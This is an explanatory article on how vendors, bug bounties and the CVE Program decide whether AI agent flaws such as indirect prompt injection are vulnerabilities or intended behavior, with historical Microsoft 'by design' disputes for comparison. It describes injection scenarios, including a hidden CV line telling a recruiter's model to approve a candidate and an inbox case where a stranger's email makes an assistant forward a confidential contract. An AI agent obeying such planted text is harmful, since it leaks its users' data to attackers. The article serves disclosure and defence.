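# Who decides whether an AI agent flaw is a vulnerability or intended behavior

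## What makes an AI agent's behavior a vulnerability?

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do, such as read another person's files. Outside researchers regularly report such weaknesses to the companies that make the products. The company then has to decide whether each report describes a vulnerability or the product working as designed, which vendors call "intended behavior", "expected behavior" or "by design". This decision is usually easy for a web server or a word processor, but it is hard for an AI agent because the same action, such as forwarding a file, may be what either the user or an attacker wanted.

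An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read mail, run commands and change files as well as answer questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agent systems as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", the surrounding code that gives the model its tools. Many disputes over agents concern prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the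 candidate for interview.

A threat model states which attackers and harms a product should withstand and which it need not. A security boundary is a line that the vendor promises to enforce, so any crossing counts as a vulnerability. For example, one of Microsoft's boundaries for Windows is that a user cannot read or alter another user's data without authorization. Researchers who find a way to cross a boundary may report it through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for qualifying reports. An accepted flaw may then get a CVE, a public identifier that security teams use to track what needs fixing, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10 using a standard formula.

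Prompt injection flaws can go through this whole process like any other flaw. The vulnerability database GCVE has a record of a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The flaw has a CVE identifier and CVSS ratings, and the record includes thanks to the researcher who reported it through GitLab's bug bounty program.

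### How the main definitions differ

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and vendors, publishes a guide to coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and giving the vendor time to fix it before publishing. The guide's *Vulnerability* page defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", meaning a written or assumed rule about who may do what with a system. The page lists design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities, alongside software defects and configuration, so a vendor does not answer a report merely by saying that it designed the product that way. A looser description further down the page is more favorable to vendors because it treats a vulnerability as probably unintended, calling it an "undesirable, exploitable, and likely unintended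 feature" that gives an attacker actions otherwise closed to them.

The CVE Program, which runs the identifier system, defines a vulnerability in two parts in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25. The first part is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is CERT/CC's phrase about violating an explicit or implicit policy. Only a semicolon separates the two parts, so it is unclear whether a case must satisfy both. The numbering authority, which is the organization that assigns CVEs for the product and often the vendor itself, judges whether a policy violation has occurred.

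The NIST glossary entry *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from NIST publications, and they disagree on whether policy or intention matters. The most widely used one covers any weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, and doesn't mention either. Several others depend on a violation of "the system's security policy". One, from a 7000-series technical report, covers a mistake in software that permits or causes "an unintended behavior". An agent that obeys a hostile email clearly fits the most widely used definition. Under the technical report's definition, a vendor could reply that it intended the agent to act on the content of emails.

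Neither CERT/CC nor the CVE Program specifies who sets the policy. NIST refers to the system's policy, but that doesn't settle the question, because an agent may answer to several parties at once. An employer may forbid staff to send contracts outside the company. The employee using the agent may never have thought about it. The vendor may warn in its documentation that the agent can act on anything it reads. Each of these is a policy, explicit or implicit. An agent that forwards a contract outside the company violates the employer's policy, probably violates the employee's, and arguably complies with the vendor's.

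Microsoft settled this question for Windows by writing the policy itself. The first test in its 2018 draft criteria was whether a bug violated "a promise made by a security boundary", as reported in The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018). Under the current version, a component is a boundary only if Microsoft has explicitly named it as one. There is a good argument for a written policy, because without one, anything that surprised a user could count as a vulnerability, and engineers wouldn't know what they had to defend. But researchers can reasonably object that a vendor with sole control of the policy can keep any behavior from counting as a vulnerability by documenting it. The word "implicit" in the CERT/CC definition supports this objection, because it covers rules that the vendor never wrote.

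Implicit policy also changes over time. The CVE rules let numbering authorities recognize new vulnerabilities because of "sociotechnical" change. One of the examples is a shift in attitudes toward protocols that send data unencrypted, which can happen without any change to the software. Because agents are new, people's expectations of them are still forming, and a vendor and a researcher can sincerely disagree about what "everybody" takes for granted.

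One response is to write the implicit policy down. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Intent Profile", a structured record of what the organization, the agent's role and its developer each permit. The paper's benchmark separates legitimate use from innocent requests outside the agent's scope, deliberate repurposing and attacks. The parties to a dispute could refer to such a profile, but they would still have to agree on who fills it in and whose constraint prevails when two conflict.

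Some researchers prefer the broader word "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Under this definition, a flaw can exist without an attacker and before any harm has occurred. That breadth is useful for a reporting form, which has to accept every kind of problem, but this definition also doesn't specify whose policy counts.

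### Why agents blur the line

With ordinary software, the vendor, the user and the researcher usually agree on what the software should do. None of them wants a malformed image to crash a phone, or a login page to let someone in without a password. They may argue about how serious such a flaw is, but seldom about whether the behavior was intended.

SQL injection, a long-standing attack on websites, shows how clear a vulnerability in conventional software can be. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database executes it as a command. The form was there to collect data, so the database should obviously treat the text as data. The repair is also obvious. David C explains that developers can use parameterized queries, which keep the attacker's text in a slot that the database engine can never interpret as an instruction.

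Agents are built to act on text. A user who asks an assistant to handle the day's mail wants it to notice that a colleague has asked for a document, and perhaps to send it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore rejects definitions that treat an action such as deleting a file as an attack in itself. In its scheme, security depends on who commanded the action, whether the agent is pursuing a permitted objective, whether the action serves that objective, and where the information flows. Two runs of an agent can produce identical log entries even though one is legitimate and the other is a theft. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, similarly told NIST that hostile input can transform what an agent does without changing its code, so the vendor may have no faulty line to find.

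The model also cannot reliably tell the two runs apart. According to David C, this is because a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can mark passages as untrusted and train the model to give them less weight, but this does not create that built-in distinction. The post calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security usage, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with language models they can only reduce the risk, not remove it.

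*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) proposes a definition based on the model's context, meaning all the text it is working from at a given moment. The model has a vulnerability if an attacker who controls part of the context can insert text that manipulates the output or alters the course of the agent's work. Almost any agent that takes in text from strangers will meet that test. The paper accepts this consequence and describes such vulnerabilities as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", since only context separates an intended instruction from a hostile one. A researcher can cite that description to argue that a behavior is insecure, and a vendor can cite it to argue that the same behavior is a feature.

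Agent failures are also probabilistic. The same email may hijack an agent on one attempt and have no effect on the next, and a fix may only cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 2%. Triage, the sorting of incoming reports, developed around bugs that either reproduce or do not. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarized the comments that companies and research groups sent to NIST and found that commenters distinguished agents from both traditional software and chatbots, repeatedly citing this unpredictability, delegated authority and persistent memory.

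The definitions are hardest to apply when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated to it. In a classic break-in, the attacker gets past a check that should have stopped them, but when an attacker gets an agent to forward a file, every check may have worked. The user gave the agent access to the files and the right to send mail, and the mail server received a properly authenticated request. A vendor looking at permissions sees nothing broken. Yet the attacker now has a copy of a file they previously couldn't access, which fits CERT/CC's looser description of actions that would not otherwise be available to an attacker.

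In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe two views of AI vulnerabilities. The first treats them as special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, which traditional threat models don't cover. The second considers only the outcome, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. The outcome view fits the CVE rules better, because numbering authorities may not base a CVE decision solely on the type of technology. But it requires knowing that the outcome was unauthorized, which is often in dispute when an agent acts on someone's behalf. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed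 that agents bring novel threats, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

### The inbox example

Suppose a user connects an assistant to a mailbox and a folder of documents, and asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message from a stranger contains text addressed to the assistant. The assistant writes the summary and also forwards a confidential contract to the stranger. This could happen in four ways. In (a), the assistant sends the file without asking for confirmation. In (b), it asks for confirmation first and the user clicks "allow". In (c), the user turned confirmations off last month. In (d), the product has no confirmation step, as in (a), but the attack works in only one run out of twenty.

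Variant (a) is the researcher's strongest case. The user asked for a summary, and nobody with authority over the contract asked for it to be sent, so sending it clearly violated an implicit policy, which is enough for CERT/CC. The variant also meets the CVE definition because confidentiality was lost, and the CVE rules count an increase in an attacker's access as a security impact. The vendor's one reasonable reply is that sending without confirmation is the default setting here. Numbering authorities may decline to treat a default as a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known, but they should treat it as one if it is surprising or poorly documented, so the case depends partly on the documentation. NIST's broad definition covers the variant. Whether its "unintended behavior" version does depends on how one describes the behavior, since the vendor intended the assistant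 to send files but presumably did not intend it to send them to anyone who asks.

In (b), the vendor can point to the user's click as explicit permission. Under the CERT/CC definition, how much that click matters depends on what the user saw. A prompt that names the contract and the stranger's address requires a real decision, and a user who approves it has arguably changed the policy. If the prompt is only "Allow the assistant to continue?", the user cannot tell from it that a policy is at stake. The CVE rules can be read either way. Under them, numbering authorities should not count well-documented or commonly understood "runtime changes made by an authorized user" as vulnerabilities, and a vendor could argue that the click was such a change. That reading is strained, because the user approved a single action and altered no setting. NIST's broad definition covers weaknesses in "internal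 controls" as well as in code, so a confirmation prompt that people cannot use sensibly may itself be the weakness.

In (c) the vendor's position is stronger. The user deliberately changed a default setting, and the CVE rules advise against calling such a change a vulnerability if its effect was well documented or commonly understood. A researcher can answer that the user gave up the chance to review the assistant's actions but did not agree to let strangers direct them. An earlier edition of CERT/CC's guide partly supports this answer. It distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, and notes that a product can be vulnerable even if only instances in a special configuration are open to attack. On that view, turning off confirmations exposes a weakness the product already had. NIST's broad definition leads to the same conclusion, but under the "unintended behavior"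 version the vendor can say that the setting worked as labeled.

None of the definitions contains a minimum success rate, so (d) is formally no different from (a). An attack that works once in twenty runs still allows a violation, and someone can still exploit it. The vendor's best argument is that if the model resists nineteen times because it was trained to, the twentieth looks like a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" mitigation, which under the CVE rules numbering authorities should not normally count as a vulnerability. But the researcher can report the stolen contract without mentioning the training. The low rate still matters a good deal in practice because, if the runs are independent, a triager who tries the attack five times has a 77% chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who sends fourteen such emails has a better than even chance of getting the file, and emails cost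 almost nothing.

### Vulnerability, bounty and fix

Disputes often conflate three questions: whether behavior like that in the inbox case is a vulnerability, whether the researcher gets paid, and whether the vendor changes the product. When a vendor rejects a report as "not eligible," it can mean that the behavior isn't a vulnerability, that the researcher won't be paid, or that the product won't change.

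Microsoft's Windows criteria list separately whether the company intends to fix a flaw and whether a bounty applies. A reported flaw normally gets a security update only if it violates the goal of a security boundary or feature and is severe enough. A real but less severe vulnerability can therefore wait for the next version of Windows. User Account Control, the window that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, is marked "no" for both a fix and a bounty. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes vendors will treat an agent's confirmation prompts as boundaries. Some other protective features get no security update by default but are covered by active bounty programs, so Microsoft may pay for a bypass that it has not promised to fix.

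A company can also pay for a report without calling the flaw a vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for reports that carry real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers hostile text that hijacks a user's agent and leaks sensitive information, provided that the behavior reproduces at least half the time. If the inbox assistant were an OpenAI product, a reliable version of (a) could earn a reward there whatever the company called it. Variant (d), which reproduces 5% of the time, would fall well short of that threshold, although it is no less a vulnerability under the definitions. A valid report can also go unpaid. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* advises vendors that pay bounties to specify which kinds of report are eligible, which implies that some valid reports are not. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the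 AI vendors they studied had no disclosure channel at all, though their products can still have vulnerabilities.

Numbering authorities should assign a CVE whether or not a fix is available. In notes from a July forum, the CVE Program (2026) recorded the view of Ray Carney, of the security company Tenable, that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether it should be addressed first.

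Calling an agent flaw "fixed" can mean that the model now resists hostile text or that a successful attack can do less. If David C is right, no vendor can make the model immune to hostile text, but the vendor can still limit what a successful attack achieves. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email then could not send the user's files anywhere. The contract would stay in its folder in all four variants, even though the model would be as easy to fool as before.

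## Who rules on a report, and in what order?

In variant (a) of the inbox example, the assistant forwards a confidential contract to a stranger without asking for confirmation. If a researcher reports this, the report may pass through a bounty platform, the vendor's security team, the CVE Program and an outside coordinator. The vendor makes the final decision at the early steps, but it loses some control once the researcher requests a CVE or publishes.

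### Submission, triage and closing

The researcher first has to find where to send the report. AI developers usually take reports through their own form or through a bounty platform, a company that runs bug bounties for vendors. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 reporting systems, list HackerOne as Anthropic's platform and Bugcrowd as OpenAI's. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about these channels or could not tell which one applied to a particular flaw. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has four required fields, and CERT/CC's has thirteen. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's and CERT/CC's, accept anonymous reports.

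On a platform, the first reader is often a triager who works for the platform rather than the vendor. The triager checks whether the report is within the program's scope, whether someone has already reported the same flaw, and whether the attack reproduces. The vendor sets the scope, and the triager has no authority to widen it. A report that passes goes to the vendor's security team, which compares it with the product's threat model and decides on severity, reward and repair.

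This arrangement filters out many worthless reports, but a triager may also close a report of an intermittent attack, like variant (d), before anyone who knows the product reads it. The researcher's best protection is to record the runs and state how many succeeded.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The guide advises vendors to reply to a researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days, and then send regular updates. It also advises them not to assume, when they assess risk, that customers have followed the recommended security settings. This advice weakens the common defense that a careful user would have restricted the agent, but a researcher cannot enforce it.

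The report ends in a closing state. The names vary between platforms, but four are typical:

- **Resolved:** the vendor accepted the report and fixed the flaw.
- **Duplicate:** someone else reported the flaw earlier. The later researcher usually gets no reward and may not be able to see the earlier report to check that it matches.
- **Informative:** the report contains useful information, but the vendor plans no action on it.
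- **Not applicable:** the triager or vendor considers the report invalid or out of scope.

A vendor that regards the forwarded contract as intended behavior will probably mark the report "informative" or "not applicable". Of the two, only "not applicable" lowers the researcher's reputation score on HackerOne.

A researcher who disagrees can add evidence to the closed report and then ask the platform to mediate. Mediators can ask the vendor to look again, and they are well placed to correct a misread scope rule or a report wrongly marked as a duplicate. They have much less basis for challenging a vendor's reply that the product behaved as designed, because the vendor wrote the rules and knows the design. The vendor is also the platform's customer, and a mediator cannot order it to accept the report.

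### Who has the first say on a CVE

A CVE request moves the question from the bounty program to the CVE Program, whose rules the vendor did not write alone. Those rules require that the numbering authority "with the most appropriate scope" get the first opportunity to assign a CVE, which the CVE Program calls the right of first refusal. For a vendor's own product, that authority is often still the vendor.

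Under the rules, other numbering authorities should agree if a vendor determines that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching recommendation for when the vendor determines that it has none. An authority facing an unusual decision should consult others. If it still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A vendor that could not classify the inbox assistant's behavior after such an effort should therefore assign it a CVE. This is only a recommendation, and it does not apply to a vendor that is sure the behavior is intended.

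The process after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public. If it is, and the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root (an organization that supervises a group of numbering authorities) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another authority to assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still private, the researcher has to open a formal dispute. A researcher whose report is refused therefore has a reason to publish, because publication brings in an outside decision-maker more directly.

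These deadlines are looser than they look. The CVE Board (2026), which governs the program, clarified in the minutes of a January meeting that the 72-hour expectation for assigning a CVE starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. For agent flaws, that determination is usually the slowest step. According to the minutes, ambiguous language has led people to misunderstand when the 72 hours start.

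For private flaws, a vendor's refusal to assign a CVE is also harder to get around if the vendor calls the behavior intended than if it calls the vulnerability too minor. If the vendor says the vulnerability is too minor, both sides agree that it exists, so the requester need not open a dispute. The program's numbering authority of last resort, which handles cases that no other authority covers, can assign the CVE. If the vendor says the behavior is intended, the requester must dispute that ruling first.

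A change in August 2026 limits the vendor's advantage. A numbering authority must now offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that restrict the activities needed to assign and publish one. An authority that doesn't effectively waives its right of first refusal. If a vendor takes reports only through a bounty program that binds researchers to secrecy, a researcher can therefore take the request to another authority.

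### AI developers and AI guidance

Several of the largest companies that build agents are numbering authorities. The CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2025), includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in an August 2025 list of authorities that gave a severity score and a weakness type in at least 98% of their recent records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list, but they may still be numbering authorities that did not meet that threshold. The list also includes HiddenLayer and Protect AI, security companies that specialize in AI, so vendors are not the only ones that can assign CVEs for AI flaws.

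A vendor that is not a numbering authority has no right of first refusal. The request then usually goes to the numbering authority of last resort run by MITRE, the nonprofit that is also the program's secretariat. MITRE prefers requests from the vendor, but it accepts one from the researcher if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable. The researcher has to identify the affected product, categorize the flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid under the program's rules.

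The program has been slower to say how its rules apply to AI. In October 2025 its AI working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems, including prompt injection, should get CVEs. The group thought most problems arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. That would shift attention to what the inbox assistant is allowed to do with a contract, and away from whether its model can resist a hostile sentence. Board members asked for precise guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit. The operational rules that took effect the following August contain no test specific to agents, and they mention AI only in an instruction not to decide based on the type of technology alone.

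### Appealing a refusal

An appeal starts with the numbering authority that refused, then goes to its Root, and then to a Top-Level Root, which is either MITRE or the US agency CISA. Google is a Root under MITRE, so an appeal against a Google decision may go to another part of Google first. Red Hat, also a Root, tells parties who reject its ruling to go to MITRE.

The CVE Program (2022) adopted its first dispute policy in September 2022. The policy gave an authority three business days to acknowledge a dispute and another five to decide it, with extensions. It placed a Council of Roots above the Top-Level Roots. The council could choose whether to hear a case, and its decision was final. The program replaced the policy in July 2025, after participants complained that the process was complex and felt like a "black box".

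A case from ordinary software shows how an appeal can go. In *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se), Daniel Stenberg describes a bug report to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, of which he is lead developer. The curl project is its own numbering authority. A researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate if a web address began with a dot. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused a CVE, because an attack required such an unlikely series of conditions that the team rated the risk "lower than LOW". Stenberg also argues that every curl CVE creates work for security teams around the world, since curl has about thirty billion installations.

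The researcher appealed to MITRE, which asked the curl team for its reasons in February, May and June and got essentially the same answer each time. On June 24, MITRE upheld the refusal and called its decision final. In its letter, MITRE quoted the team's reasoning and agreed with it, but gave no separate technical analysis. The refusal may well have been right, but a researcher who appeals a "by design" ruling can't count on the reviewer to examine the product independently.

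Vendors can also lose disputes over whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Board's January minutes describe an anonymized case in which a vendor did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second numbering authority took the researcher's side and brought the dispute to MITRE, which put the two organizations in touch. The second authority eventually published the CVE record. The researcher probably benefited from the support of an organization that could assign CVEs itself. When CyberScoop asked about authorities that might hide flaws, Alec Summers of MITRE said the dispute process helps when an outside researcher finds something that the authority denies.

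After a valid dispute, MITRE's authority of last resort can assign a CVE within another authority's scope if the other authority belongs to MITRE's part of the program. It treats the case as an ordinary request and prioritizes it alongside its other pending work. It looks for reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, and it publishes records only for public flaws. It leaves all negotiation over timing and repair to the researcher and the vendor. A researcher who wants a CVE for the inbox flaw over the vendor's objection must therefore expect the flaw's essential details to become public.

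### What a "disputed" tag means

If a vendor still insists that the behavior is intended after a CVE exists, the CVE record can carry a "disputed" tag. Under the current rules, whoever adds the tag must explain the disagreement in the record, and program members who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. The CVE remains in place, with the tag as a warning to security teams, who decide for themselves what to do.

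The CVE Program has long dealt with disputes over intended behavior. *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an earlier guide from the program, acknowledged that one person's vulnerability can be "another person's intended functionality". In an example from the 2022 policy, a researcher claims a vulnerability, the vendor says that the technology is "behaving as intended", and the evidence cannot settle the matter. The vendor may then dispute the record. The policy also noted that a patch does not by itself prove that a vulnerability existed.

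Most disputed records are not rejected. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted 120 records from 2025 that still carried the "disputed" tag in January 2026, out of about 40,000 records for the year. Numbering authorities had rejected 18 records from 2025 after a dispute. Rejection was much more common for records from 2024, with 105 still tagged and 82 rejected. From 2023 through 2025, the records still tagged made up about three quarters of the combined total of tagged and rejected records.

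Those counts cover all kinds of software, and they omit refusals like curl's, which leave no record to tag. A security team can see a vendor's objection to a published CVE, but it can't find flaws in the CVE list that a vendor kept out of it. The CVE Board has also discussed records that stay disputed permanently. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final ruling, while others thought it more useful to show both positions and let users judge them in their own setting.

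### Disclosure when the vendor sees nothing to fix

A researcher does not need a CVE to publish. The norms of coordinated disclosure mostly concern how long to wait before publishing. On the vendor's side, the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and its companion ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing flaws internally. Under ISO/IEC 30111, a vendor verifies a report before developing a fix and can end the process there if it finds no vulnerability. ISO/IEC 29147 recognizes outside coordinators, but neither standard gives them power to overrule the vendor.

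Fixed disclosure deadlines put pressure on slow vendors. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If they don't, it publishes at the deadline. By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

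CERT/CC can also step in when a vendor does not engage. According to Longpre and colleagues, it accepts vulnerability reports about any AI system. It can contact the vendor on the researcher's behalf, bring in other companies whose products have the same flaw, and publish a note describing the problem and the vendor's response. The researcher gets a credible intermediary, and customers get an account that neither side wrote alone. CERT/CC cannot make the vendor change its ruling or its product, and it does not take on every case.

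All of these norms are based on the assumption that a fix is coming. CISA and its partners describe the waiting period as time to develop and test a fix, and advise vendors to publish CVE records promptly once they have "confirmed and mitigated" a vulnerability. A report that the vendor closes as intended behavior never reaches that point. The researcher can still follow the deadlines for publishing, but no longer has the main reason to wait.

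Researchers have a strong argument for publishing at that stage. If the behavior is intended, users are entitled to know about it, and the vendor cannot easily justify keeping secret how its product normally works. The vendor's best reply is also strong, namely that a working attack can hurt users whether or not it is called a vulnerability, and that customers may need time to change their settings. A researcher can address the vendor's concern by describing the behavior, its consequences and any protective settings, while withholding the text that triggers the behavior.

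Bounty terms may still forbid researchers from publishing without the vendor's consent, even after the vendor has closed the report. CISA and its partners advise vendors against blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements. Under the CVE Program's August rule, vendors that offer no unrestricted way to request a CVE lose the right of first refusal, but the rule does not release researchers from terms they have already accepted. Researchers who expect a "by design" answer therefore have reason to read the terms before submitting a report.

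### Which powers the vendor holds alone

Within this process, the vendor alone decides whether to change the product. It also controls the report's closing state and the reward, subject to what it has promised in its program. The vendor writes the threat model and scope rules that triagers and mediators apply.

The vendor rules first on the CVE, but a Root or MITRE can overrule it, and the CVE Board can revoke the status of a numbering authority that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules. The vendor can contest a record that another authority has published, but it cannot remove that record merely by declaring the behavior intended. It also cannot stop a researcher who has not agreed to stay silent from publishing. None of these outside decisions obliges the vendor to fix anything, so the inbox assistant could have a published CVE and a CERT/CC note and still forward the contract.

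## How did "by design" disputes end before AI agents?

Long before AI agents existed, vendors closed security reports by saying the product worked as designed. In the best-known disputes, the vendor usually changed the product eventually but did not always concede that the old behavior had been a vulnerability. Most of these cases involve Microsoft, so they are better evidence of Microsoft's habits than of the whole industry's.

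### AutoRun, a feature that spread worms

AutoRun was a Windows feature that could start a program when a user inserted a disc or USB drive. It saved people from having to find an installer, and some makers of USB drives built products around it. It also let malware spread between computers on USB drives.

Microsoft regarded a faulty off switch for AutoRun as a vulnerability, but AutoRun itself as intended. Microsoft (2008) confirmed in August that Windows could run code from a USB drive even after an administrator had disabled AutoRun. The following January, the government alert *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* (US-CERT, 2009) warned that Microsoft's instructions for disabling the feature did not fully work, which "could be considered a vulnerability". Microsoft's blog post *Comments on US-CERTs Advisory on Auto-Run* replied that the instructions did work once customers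 had installed an existing fix. Microsoft began delivering that fix automatically in February 2009, but it helped only people who had turned AutoRun off.

In April 2009, Microsoft announced in *Changes in Windows to Meet Changes in Threat Landscape* (2009) that Windows would stop running AutoRun tasks from USB drives, citing a rise in malware that abused this default behavior, above all the Conficker worm. Users of older versions of Windows could download the change from August 25, 2009, but automatic updates did not include it until February 8, 2011, according to the advisory in which Microsoft (2009) recorded each update.

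Even then, Microsoft labeled the change a "non-security update". Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explained that Microsoft used "vulnerability" to mean "accidental functionality" that lets someone violate a system's security, whereas AutoRun was "by design". CERT/CC's definition also covers design decisions, so it does not support that distinction. Shostack also reasoned that a security update should fix a problem and all its known variants, whereas this update deliberately left AutoRun working for CDs and DVDs.

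After the update, Microsoft's removal tool found fewer infections by malware that used AutoRun. By May 2011, infections per scanned computer had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista compared with 2010, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). Such malware often spread in other ways too, so the update may not explain the whole drop. Still, the default seems to have done a lot of harm while Microsoft was calling it a feature.

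### Follina and DogWalk

Follina and DogWalk were flaws in the same Windows program, the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool, which collects information for Microsoft's support staff. Follina let a malicious Word document make the tool run an attacker's commands. A bachelor's thesis had described the underlying weakness in August 2020.

On April 12, 2022, the research group Shadow Chaser told Microsoft that attackers were already using the Follina flaw. Microsoft closed the report on April 21, according to Security Boulevard's *Broken Windows* (2022). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Exploitation of ‘Follina’ Zero-Day Vulnerability* quotes Microsoft as calling it "not a security related issue". SecureWorld (2022) reported that Microsoft reached this verdict because it believed the tool required a password before running anything.

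On May 27, another researcher tweeted about a malicious Word document that few antivirus products detected, as Krebs on Security (2022) recounted. Three days later, Microsoft (2022) issued CVE-2022-30190 and published a workaround. It released a fix on June 14 and another on July 12.

Microsoft had known about the attacks since April, so exploitation alone does not explain the reversal. The main change in May was publicity, which also led outside researchers to confirm that the attack worked on several versions of Office. But the April decision looks like a factual mistake about the password rather than a deliberate judgment that users should accept the risk. A vendor can correct such a mistake quickly without changing its threat model.

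The dispute over DogWalk, a flaw in Microsoft's diagnostic tool, took more than two and a half years to end. In December 2019, the researcher Imre Rad reported that a troubleshooting file could make the tool save an attacker's program in a folder from which Windows would start it at the next login. Microsoft replied that the attacker still had to persuade someone to download and open the file, as with an ordinary virus. *Microsoft Diagnostic Tool "DogWalk" Package Path Traversal Gets Free Micropatches (CVE-2022-34713)* (Kolsek, 2022) quotes the reply at length, including the sentence "No security boundaries are being bypassed" and the argument that the attack did nothing "the user couldn't do already".

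Kolsek, whose company supplies unofficial patches, thought this did "not sound unreasonable" but disagreed with the conclusion. All major browsers would download the file, a single click would open it, and the tool showed none of the warnings Windows users see when opening other risky downloads. A person who opens a troubleshooting file has not agreed to install a stranger's program. Microsoft's argument about what the user could already do would also apply to the assistant in the inbox example, since its user could have emailed the contract to the stranger too.

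Rad's *diagcab directory traversal leading to arbitrary code execution* disclosed the flaw on January 15, 2020, and noted that Microsoft had refused to fix it. The case was formally closed on June 1 of that year, according to Ford's *Customer Advisory*. The flaw got little attention until the Follina vulnerability drew researchers back to the diagnostic tool in 2022. Kolsek's company released a free patch on June 7, 2022, while Microsoft was still declining to issue one, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft won't fix 'Dogwalk' zero-day from 2020*.

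On August 4, Microsoft told Rad that DogWalk was a security issue after all, according to Sophos' *Microsoft squares away 121-CVE Patch Tuesday for August*. Microsoft released a fix on August 9, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw. It described the patched bug as "a variant" of DogWalk, and Rad told The Stack that it was unclear why Microsoft used this wording.

Ford reports that Microsoft reassessed the case because it had updated its "Windows bug bar", the standard it uses to rate severity. Cluley (2022), in *Years after claiming DogWalk wasn't a vulnerability, Microsoft confirms flaw*, quotes a less formal explanation from Microsoft security researcher Johnathan Norman, who thanked "everyone who yelled at us to fix it". Rad's technical argument had been public since January 2020, so a good argument was evidently not enough to change Microsoft's decision. The new standard, the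 publicity and the attacks came close together, so the timing does not show which mattered most.

### Threats to publish, threats to sue

A researcher can also pressure a vendor by announcing a plan to publish. In 2022, the security company Tenable reported two flaws in Azure Synapse, Microsoft's cloud data analysis service. Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, complained that Microsoft quietly fixed one and played down the risk. In his account, quoted in The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, Microsoft privately acknowledged how serious the problem was 89 days after the first report, and only after Tenable said it would go public. The timeline in Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Synapse Analytics Privilege Escalation* shows that the two companies were still arguing in early June over whether one issue was security-related.

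Microsoft told The Record that it had addressed the issues and that it assigned CVEs only when customers had to take action. Customers of a cloud service cannot install the fix themselves, so Microsoft had a reasonable case that an alert would have given them nothing to do. Yoran answered that customers needed to know so they could check whether anyone had already attacked them. In June 2024, Microsoft changed its policy and began issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install.

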